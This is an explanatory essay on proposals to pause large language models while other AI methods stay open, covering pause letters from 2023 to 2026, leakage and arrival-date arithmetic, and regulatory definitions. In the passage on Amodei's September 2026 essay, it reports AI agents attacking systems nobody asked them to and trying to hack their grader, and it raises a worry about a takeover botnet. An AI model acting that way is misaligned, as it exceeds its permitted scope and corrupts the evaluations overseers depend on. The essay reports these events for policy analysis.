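# Pausing Large Language Models While Other AI Methods Remain Available

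## Language models, deep learning and calls for a pause

A moratorium on large language models would temporarily halt the training or use of the type of AI that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have asked for various halts or slowdowns, most of which apply to language models in wording or in effect. Critics object that language models are only one part of a much larger field. If the rest of the field stays open, they argue, money, chips and researchers will move into it, and the same dangers will reappear in another kind of system. Judging that objection requires knowing what the rest of the field contains and what supporters of a pause have asked for.

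### How the methods fit together

Artificial intelligence, the loosest of these terms, covers any technique for making computers do things that seem to require intelligence, including programs whose every rule a person wrote by hand. Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs get their behaviour from data or from trial and error. Deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model is a deep neural network trained mainly to predict text. Language models are therefore part of deep learning, so anyone who says that a pause on them would leave deep learning untouched can only mean the rest of deep learning.

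The transformer is a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It does not fit the nesting of the other terms, because nearly every large language model uses it, but so do many systems that generate images, predict protein structures or steer robots.

Training works in much the same way across deep learning. The network makes a prediction, a formula scores how wrong it was, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. Model families differ mostly in what the network predicts and where the score comes from.

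A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, a network can only keep that penalty low by picking up grammar, a great many facts, and some ability to follow an argument. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The result is a general tool, useful for answering questions, writing software and carrying out long tasks on a computer.

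A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error rather than by copying text. It takes actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot body, and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well things went. The algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely next time. Because the aim is the highest expected *total* reward, an agent can learn to give up a pawn now to win the game later. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go this way by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. The method suits problems that have a clear score and that the agent can easily practice many times.

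World models learn to predict how an environment changes. They are trained much like language models, but on video or sensor readings instead of text. Given the last few moments and perhaps an action, the network predicts the next moment. World models are mainly used for planning, because a robot or driverless car can test an action in the model before taking it in the real world.

Specialised models do one kind of task. Developers of a protein model such as AlphaFold give the network the chemical sequences of proteins together with the three-dimensional shapes that laboratories have measured, and it learns to get from the first to the second. A weather model learns from decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead. (Strictly, that makes it a world model too. The labels follow use as much as technique.)

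Actual products combine the methods described above. Developers of a current language model usually start with text prediction, but they also train the same network on images and often sound. They then apply a large amount of reinforcement learning, typically on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the answer. Finally, they connect the model to a search engine, a web browser and a place to run code. The resulting system began as a language model, but its training also makes it partly a reinforcement-learning agent. Robotics companies also combine methods, taking a language model that can read images and training it further to output movements. Anyone who wants to pause "language models", or who claims that "other methods" would continue, therefore has to decide which of these combined systems count as language models.

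### Training compute

Training compute, the usual measure of how much arithmetic these models need, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP. For language models, a rule of thumb puts it at about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out the corrections. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

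Some proposals for a pause set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, one H100 would need about 800 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand would need about a month. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so they have to be close together, with very fast connections and roughly ten megawatts of power. That is why only organisations with a great deal of money run the largest training jobs. It is also why people who favour a pause so often talk about chips, because a building full of them is much easier to find than an algorithm. Compute is counted the same way whatever the method, so an operation spent on video counts as much as one spent on text.

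### The letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI laboratories to stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and outside auditors would enforce them. The signatories also wanted new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

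The letter drew 31,810 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. Gary Marcus also signed. He is a psychologist who has long argued that language models are the wrong approach to intelligence and that researchers should try others, so at least one prominent supporter of the pause would have been pleased to see research shift to other methods.

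The body of the letter does not use the term "language model". It called only for a step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not for "a pause on AI development in general". A few days later, Akhil (2023) described the request in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* as a pause on training large models, without specifying what kind. When people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute answered that most researchers regarded training compute as a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold.

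The debate came to centre on language models largely because the proposed pause used GPT-4 as its threshold. GPT-4 was a language model, and so were the rival systems that companies were building in the spring of 2023 to overtake it. A request to stop training anything stronger was in practice a request to stop training larger language models, whatever its writers thought about video or robots.

Some reactions at the time concerned the letter's scope. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Other critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected that the letter distracted from harms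 AI was already causing. The laboratories did not pause, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

### "General" systems and superintelligence

PauseAI, a campaign group that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, turned the letter's request into something closer to a treaty proposal. The October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024) asked for a halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee their safety and keep them under democratic control. The halt has no end date, and the group said that if the safety problem has no solution, nobody should ever train such systems. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve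 large training runs and, separately, the release of finished models. Inspectors would rely on chip tracking, energy monitoring and whistleblowers.

PauseAI exempted "narrow AI systems", giving image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example. The group thus distinguished between general and narrow systems, without mentioning text. A protein model would clearly be exempt, but a very large world model or a reinforcement-learning agent capable of many tasks might not be. The group also considered a longer period than the 2023 letter covered. It expected training to become steadily cheaper and suggested limits on publishing more efficient training methods, citing the transformer as an example of how much one publication can change.

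By February 2025 PauseAI had removed GPT-4 from its headline demand and was asking instead for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". Its detailed criteria replaced GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold barely changed. It still applied mostly to language models, since a system has to read and answer exam questions to reach it.

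The next large appeal, a single-sentence statement released by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, dropped the earlier yardsticks. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. Early signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. The institute's website has since listed 134,015 signatures. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The ban would cover any superintelligence, which nobody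 has yet built, whether or not it grew out of a language model. It would not by itself stop anyone from training the next language model unless that model looked likely to be superintelligent.

### The calls of 2026

In 2026 AI companies and their employees joined these calls, though they mostly asked for something milder than a pause. In June, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said that a real pause would require major developers in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. In July 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories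 worried that automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, might make abilities grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked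 computers.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and studying them for such dangers would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two now could be very valuable.

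Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the heads of the main rival laboratories backed Amodei within nine hours. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right"; Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their calls for a slowdown were a bid to have regulation written in their favour. Berkowitz also noted that no one in China was having a similar change of heart, and Amodei accepted that American companies could slow by no more than their lead over Chinese ones. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home, the pursuit of profit (Anthropic was preparing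 to sell shares to the public) and resistance from President Trump as other obstacles.

This agreement among rivals is evidence that people close to the technology are worried, but it is poor evidence that they support a moratorium. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation based on testing, outside evaluators and speed limits. Like the employees in July, he described what he wanted to slow by its abilities and its rate of improvement. He had in mind language models in the mixed, tool-using sense, but nothing in his proposal depends on the systems being language models.

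As of early December 2026, no government has imposed a moratorium on training language models. The only halts on record are short ones that companies imposed on themselves. The White House answered the September calls with an accord that six AI companies signed at the end of that month. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

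*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce it, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Three further bills in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but all three were still proposals on 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, a check that comes after training. Hashim and colleagues think the act would put into law roughly what the Trump administration already does.

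## The argument that other methods would carry on

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, opposed the 2023 letter and pointed out how much AI work it would leave alone. In an essay for Wired that April, she wrote that language models get most of the attention, but companies, universities and hobbyists are doing many other kinds of AI work, so nobody can stop the dangerous research and let only the rest continue. This was not her main complaint. In Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, she called the proposal "very vague and ineffective" and asked for rules on the models people were already using, such as more openness about training data and laws on where and when companies may use them.

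Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), went further. By AGI he means a system that can generalise creatively beyond its experience, as people do. In *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) argued that large language models (LLMs) cannot become AGI because they only recombine what is in their enormous training data. He wrote that a model that had seen only music from before 1900 would never invent jazz. If asked to combine West African rhythms with classical harmony, it would produce "some sort of polyrhythmic Mozart". If he is right, a pause on GPT-5 would stop a useful product but leave other research towards AGI free to continue. In a shorter op-ed for Fox News, he wrote that "pausing LLM research is not pausing AGI research".

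Goertzel then added that a pause might well bring AGI sooner if the engineers working on GPT-5 moved to other kinds of AGI research. But he called such a move "not likely" and expected companies to put those engineers on whatever made money quickly. He listed faster AGI among the things that might go right in a pause, though people who fear AGI would consider it a harm. Goertzel wanted research to shift. He leads SingularityNET, a decentralised AI platform, and is building a rival design called OpenCog Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logic and evolutionary methods.

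Hyperon also uses language models as components, so Goertzel thought a pause could slow AGI down. According to the same article, then, a pause could leave progress toward AGI unchanged, speed it up or slow it down, depending on what the engineers do next and how much other designs need better language models. Those conditions are reasonable, but they make the claim that "pausing LLM research is not pausing AGI research" much too confident.

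Goertzel listed long chains of careful reasoning among the things language models could not manage without fundamental changes to their architecture. From 2024 onwards, developers got language models to do this by training them to reason step by step and giving them more computation per answer. Goertzel had said that his reassurance would no longer apply if OpenAI built a radically different design and kept calling it GPT. Today's models are trained with so much reinforcement learning that it is unclear whether he should count them as language models or as the different kind of system he had in mind.

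Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI, considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In October 2026 he spoke in Seoul against slowing AI down. *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026) reports that he said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He thought robots would need a completely new kind of system. He expects no method to produce a sudden takeover, because AI improves gradually and in many fields at once. So although he shares Goertzel's doubts about language models, he does not make Goertzel's argument that a pause would miss the dangerous method.

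### The four premises

Written out in order, the argument needs four premises:

1. The pause covers only one class of AI, large language models.
2. Methods outside that class can produce the harms that worry the pause's supporters.
3. During a pause, money, chips and researchers would move to those methods.
4. They would move fast enough to matter.

Luccioni made only the claim about coverage, and her argument does not commit her to the other claims. Goertzel asserted that other methods could produce AGI and that LLMs could not, but he doubted that the engineers would move to those methods.

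Whether a pause covers only language models depends on its wording, and the objection often assumes a narrower wording than supporters chose. The Future of Life Institute letter never restricted its request to text. Murray, writing for the University of California, describes a narrower request from March 2023, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission calling for the suspension of large language models. More recent calls are broader. The laboratory employees who signed the July 2026 letter wrote of pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) found this wording careful and slightly vague, but it fits any technique. In the 2026 forum discussion *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a commenter disputed the idea that a pause would leave robotics unaffected, arguing that most supporters propose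 limiting the supply of AI chips and that advanced robots need a lot of chips to train.

The premise that other methods would carry on is true of a pause that names language models, but false of several actual proposals. Some rules fall in between because they are general on paper but in practice cover only language models, since nothing else is big enough yet. A pause can also leave a loophole for other language models. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarises a 2023 debate in which Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause, predicted that developers would build models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and use them more efficiently.

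Whether the premise about harms is true depends on the harm. It is weak for mass-produced propaganda, since few methods other than language models can write it. It is stronger for chemical weapons. Goertzel mentioned a well-known case in which chemists made a drug-discovery program search for toxic molecules and got 40,000 candidates in about six hours. He thought they had used ChatGPT, but they used a specialised model for designing molecules and published the result months before ChatGPT existed, so the case supports the premise better than he realised. He was not very alarmed by it, because he thought terrorists would find it harder to get hold of the agents than to think of them. For loss of control over a very capable general system, the harm behind most calls for a pause, the premise holds only if some other method also becomes general.

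The premises about movement are predictions about companies and investors. A researcher who is free to work on world models may prefer to wait six months, and may have to wait for chips as well. On speed, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) supports the objectors. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new method could give it a great deal of computing power almost at once. Alexander was answering people who say that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, rather than writing about pauses. He also thinks laboratories will not risk new methods while larger language models keep improving, and that if progress stopped they would spend a few confused months trying existing ideas. A legal halt might have much the same effect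 as a technical one, at least if companies expected it to last.

### Three conclusions

If all four premises are true, some of the danger returns through other methods, and the pause does less than its supporters hoped. Critics often go further and say that the pause does nothing, or that it makes matters worse. They move between these three claims as if they differed only in emphasis.

The claim that a pause does nothing needs quite different support from the claim that it backfires. To show that a pause does nothing, a critic has to show either that the danger returns in full or that language models posed none of it to begin with. Goertzel argued the latter, which doesn't depend on effort shifting to other methods. To show that a pause backfires, a critic has to show that the new danger exceeds the old. Even if every chip and engineer moved to another method, they might achieve less there,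 so either that method has to be more dangerous or the same effort has to get further with it.

A pause, like most rules, can be worth having even if it does less than hoped. For example, a speed limit on one road sends some drivers down another, so a council deciding whether to keep it has to count the accidents on both.

### A leakage rate

Climate economists measure a similar effect, called carbon leakage. When some countries restrict carbon emissions, a steelworks may move to a country that does not, and lower demand for fuel makes it cheaper elsewhere. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the reduction inside them.

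The same ratio works for a pause. Let *D* be the danger that the pause removes inside the paused class, and let the leakage rate *L* be the danger added outside the class divided by *D*. Then

net danger removed = *D*(1 − *L*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pause on language models removes 80 units of danger, and the effort it displaces adds 20 units in world models and elsewhere. Then *L* = 20/80 = 0.25, and the pause reduces danger by 60 units overall. If the displaced effort adds 100 units instead, *L* = 1.25, and the pause increases danger by 20 units overall. The break-even point is *L* = 1. Between 0 and 1, the pause still reduces danger, but by less than hoped.

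*L* can also be negative. If other methods depend on language models, as Hyperon does, a pause slows them too. If a pause removes 80 units inside the class and 10 outside, *L* is −0.125 and the net gain is 90. People who make the substitution argument seldom consider this case, though Goertzel did.

The formula doesn't work for his main argument. If language models could never become dangerous in the way he has in mind, *D* is zero, and the formula can't divide by it. We can still use the plain difference, danger removed minus danger added, which is zero if the engineers stay away from AGI and negative if they start working on it. But then the pause fails because it aims at the wrong thing, and calling this leakage would wrongly suggest that tighter restrictions might help.

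Models disagree a good deal about leakage rates even for carbon, which people can count in tonnes. The IPCC reviewed one study that put leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, at 10.5%, with a range of 5 to 15%, and another that put it anywhere from 25% to 130%. The high figures came from assuming, among other things, that steel from different countries is interchangeable and that factories get cheaper to run as they grow. The panel thought rates above 100% unlikely in practice. The industries that can easily move account for only 15 to 20% of industrialised countries' emissions, transport costs and local conditions keep much production at home, and governments tend to exempt the firms most likely to leave.

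Those percentages don't carry over to AI, but the reasons behind them do, up to a point. Leakage is high when the substitute does the same job and switching to it is easy, so a critic who predicts a rate above one should be able to name a method that is that good a substitute for a language model. The rate is also hard to estimate because nobody knows what a unit of danger is. Even for carbon, one review that the panel cites argued that a single leakage figure is too simple a basis for policy.

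The IPCC's leakage is between countries, and most of the argument in 2023 was also about leakage between countries. Goertzel and Belrose expected developers in countries outside a pause to pull ahead of those inside it. That is a separate objection, which applies just as much to a pause covering every method. If a pause leaks to both other methods and other countries, the two rates can be added, as long as no project is counted twice. A pause that leaks 0.25 to other methods and 0.3 to other countries removes 45% of the danger it appears to remove.

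### Arrival dates

A leakage rate leaves out time, and a pause is mostly a way of buying time. An alternative is to ask when the first dangerous system would arrive by any method. Suppose language models would get there in year *A* and some other method in year *B*. A pause of *p* years moves the first date to *A* + *p*, while diverted effort brings the second forward by *s* years, to *B* − *s*. What counts is whichever comes first, so

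years gained = min(*A* + *p*, *B* − *s*) − min(*A*, *B*)

The table works through four cases. The dates are again illustrations and nobody's forecast.

| Case | First arrival without a pause | First arrival with a pause | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in 2030, other method brought forward from 2040 to 2036, indefinite pause | 2030 | 2036 | 6 |
| Same dates, two-year pause | 2030 | 2032 | 2 |
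| Language models never, other method brought forward from 2036 to 2033 | 2036 | 2033 | −3 |
| Language models in 2030, other method brought forward from 2031 to 2029, indefinite pause | 2030 | 2029 | −1 |

When language models are well ahead, diversion to other methods reduces the gain from an indefinite pause from ten years to six. It doesn't reduce the gain from a two-year pause, because language models resume and arrive in 2032, long before the other method is ready. The availability of other methods is therefore a stronger objection to long pauses than to short ones. In this example, extending the pause beyond six years achieves nothing unless the rule also covers the other method.

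If language models are not on the way to danger, the pause brings danger three years sooner. This is Goertzel's scenario, except that the engineers do move to other methods. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, judged a pause probably counterproductive for a similar reason. The last row shows that a pause can bring danger sooner even if language models are in the lead, when a rival method is only a year behind and the pause speeds it up by two years.

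Nobody knows which method leads, so let *q* be the probability that the first row is right, and suppose that otherwise the third is. An indefinite pause then gains 6*q* − 3(1 − *q*) years on average, which is positive when *q* is more than one third. On these invented dates, someone could think language models are probably a dead end and still expect the pause to gain time. Different dates would change the one-third threshold.

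Alexander's 2026 essay uses Lindy's law to estimate roughly how far off a rival is. This rule of thumb says that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if *T* years have passed since the last big discovery, the chance of waiting at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the chance of another three years without an equally important invention is 9/12, and the chance of one within that time is 25%. For something as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is roughly 25% within five years. A single interval is thin evidence, but it is enough to make certainty that a rival is decades away look unwise. Alexander also expects the growing number of researchers to bring discoveries sooner than the rule predicts.

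The formula can overstate the gain from a short pause because it assumes that language models start again exactly where they stopped. Alexander pointed out in 2023 that chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies might make up much of the lost progress in one jump when it ended. If they recovered half of it, the two-year pause would gain only one year, and the sudden jump might be dangerous.

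The strength of this argument depends on the aim of the pause as well as the dates. Some supporters want a short pause just before systems become dangerous, so that safety researchers have advanced models to study and time to study them. Others want a pause that lasts until a regulator exists. A few years is enough for either purpose, so a rival method expected in 2036 is a minor worry. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a much longer delay in July 2026, with no superintelligence until 2040. With the dates in the first row, a pause on language models alone would fall four years short. The group's own plan, to slow AI research and spread power among more companies and countries, does not depend on which AI method is used. General limits on computing power can in principle stay effective longer than a rule about one technique.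 When Alexander tried drastic limits in a public forecasting tool in 2023, they moved its date from 2040 to 2070 at the latest.

### Harms from models already released

Delaying new models does not address the problems with those already released. Vice reported at the time that Timnit Gebru found it ironic that the letter passed over the problems with GPT-4 itself. The letter had cited a 2021 paper on the risks of language models by Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who published a reply. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they argued that the real harms come from people and companies deploying automated systems, and asked for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

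*D* is close to zero for harms of this kind, whatever happens to other methods, because the models have already been released and people keep using them. *D* could even be slightly negative. Goertzel objected that stopping at GPT-4 would leave everyone with a chatbot that makes things up, even though its successor might do so less often.

A moratorium on *use* would cover these harms, as would the laws Luccioni asked for, but users could switch to existing alternatives. An employer forbidden to sort job applications with a language model could buy an older program that scores them by keywords and past hiring decisions. That program needs no new research or large data centre, and it may be no fairer.

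## What narrow and broad pauses would cover

Inspectors enforcing a pause would need a test for which models and training runs it covers, and that test would determine whether other AI methods could continue. Lawmakers and campaigners have used six kinds of test, based on the technique, the type of output, the training compute, what the finished system can do, what people use it for, and the company or building where the work happens.

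Few of the texts that contain such tests propose a pause. The 2023 letter did. Senator Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently, and several politicians want to halt data centre construction, which would not itself pause training. The European AI Act, California's law on advanced models and most of the federal bills of 2026 let companies keep training but impose duties on them. Their definitions still matter because anyone drafting a pause would face the same problem and would probably start from their wording.

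### The technique

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, defined AI as software made with at least one of the methods listed in an annex. The annex had three groups: machine learning, "including deep learning"; methods that use logic and stored knowledge, such as the expert systems of the 1980s; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The Commission would have updated the list as new methods appeared.

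The third group covered much ordinary software. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical approach, and a route planner uses search. In December 2022 the EU's member governments removed the group because they wanted a clearer line between AI and simpler programs. The European Parliament preferred a definition close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, partly because it left room for new technology. The final Act of 2024 has no annex listing techniques. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or content.

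The list also did not prepare the EU for ChatGPT. It included deep learning, so a chatbot counted as AI. But the proposal attached most of its duties to particular uses, such as hiring and policing, and a chatbot is not built for any particular one. The EU then "scrambled to modify its AI Act to address generative models", according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

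American drafters have also moved away from defining AI by its methods. In June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defined AI partly by its methods, including "cognitive architectures and neural networks". In July, Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's two sponsors, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 statute that names no technique.

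A pause on language models would need a far shorter list than the European one, and a short list is easy to escape. Suppose the rule forbids training a transformer to predict the next token of text. A developer could keep the text, the chips and the purpose, and swap in a different network. Or the developer could keep the transformer and change the training task. Researchers have already built good language models in both ways. Extending the rule to all transformers would deal with the second trick, but it would also stop protein and weather models that use the design. Extending it to all deep learning would stop software that looks for tumours in scans. (One draft treaty reverses the approach and permits only methods on an approved list.)

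### The output

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models count as "general-purpose", a label that brings duties to document the model and respect copyright. A model normally counts if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would qualify. The Commission included models that generate language because language is useful for communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning, so these models can do more kinds of task than others. It considered image and video generators less versatile but still flexible enough to include.

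The Commission also gave examples of models that do not count, even at 10^24 FLOP. It excludes models for playing chess or video games, and models of weather patterns or physical systems, because they do not generate language or pictures. It also excludes a speech transcription model that uses enough compute and produces text, because the model can only transcribe. A definition based on output therefore also needs a test of generality.

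Of the six tests, output comes closest to what most people mean by "language model", and a pause based on it would be narrow. It would not cover systems that act instead of writing, or much of the research that LeCun hopes will replace language models. For example, V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun still worked there, learns from video but predicts a compressed numerical description of what comes next, so it produces neither text nor pictures.

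Without a minimum amount of compute, the rule would cover translation apps and the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. People can also write chess moves, DNA sequences and robot commands as text, so lawyers would have to decide whether a model that outputs a chess move such as "Nf3" is generating language.

### Training compute

A compute threshold applies regardless of a model's technique or output. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why governments like such thresholds. Regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but people often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. A developer must plan a large run's compute in advance, so a regulator can use that figure to decide which runs to examine before they start. Belfield also expects the burden to be light, since only a few companies can afford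 such runs.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses 10^26, the same figure as President Biden's rescinded order on AI, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. New York, Illinois and the June federal draft also use 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of these texts imposes a pause. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

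Besides compute, SB 53 considers whether a system is a "foundation model", meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The FRONTIER Act copies these three conditions almost word for word. They exclude a chess program of any size, but they also exclude some dangerous systems, however large, such as the drug-discovery program that suggested 40,000 toxic molecules, because it was built for one task. None of the conditions is specific to text, so a world model that learned from all kinds of video and could serve many purposes would probably meet all three.

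The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers a developer who has started training and "intends to use" more computing power than the threshold. A pause would also need to cover models still in training, because a test that applied only to finished models would come too late. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into two smaller ones.

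A fixed compute threshold misses more models as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 10^25 in two years. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, aim to cover the models that pose catastrophic risk, and take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. But the official could only raise the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged the same weakness when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

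A threshold based only on compute would also cover harmless models, such as a very large weather model. Lowering the threshold would cover more of them, but a rule can set different thresholds for different fields. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Ability

The 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" defines the class by ability, though the institute later offered compute as a proxy. Read literally, it covers any method that does better than GPT-4. This definition is hard to apply because, as Belfield notes, a pause on training has to take effect before anyone can test the trained system. In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI tried to solve this by covering models that *seemed likely* to exceed GPT-4, which makes the rule depend on a forecast.

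A fixed capability limit covers more models as time passes. Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024 with 70 billion parameters, scored 86% on MMLU, the exam score that PauseAI later adopted as its limit. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The exam limit would therefore cover a model that falls below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A limit set at GPT-4's level would by now also halt the training of many cheap models that few people consider dangerous.

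A pause could instead use a threshold that moves as AI improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. That definition works well for its purpose, deciding whom to audit, but it would make an odd pause. If the leading laboratories stopped today, the threshold would keep rising for a year until it reached their present level, and their rivals would be free to train models almost up to that level.

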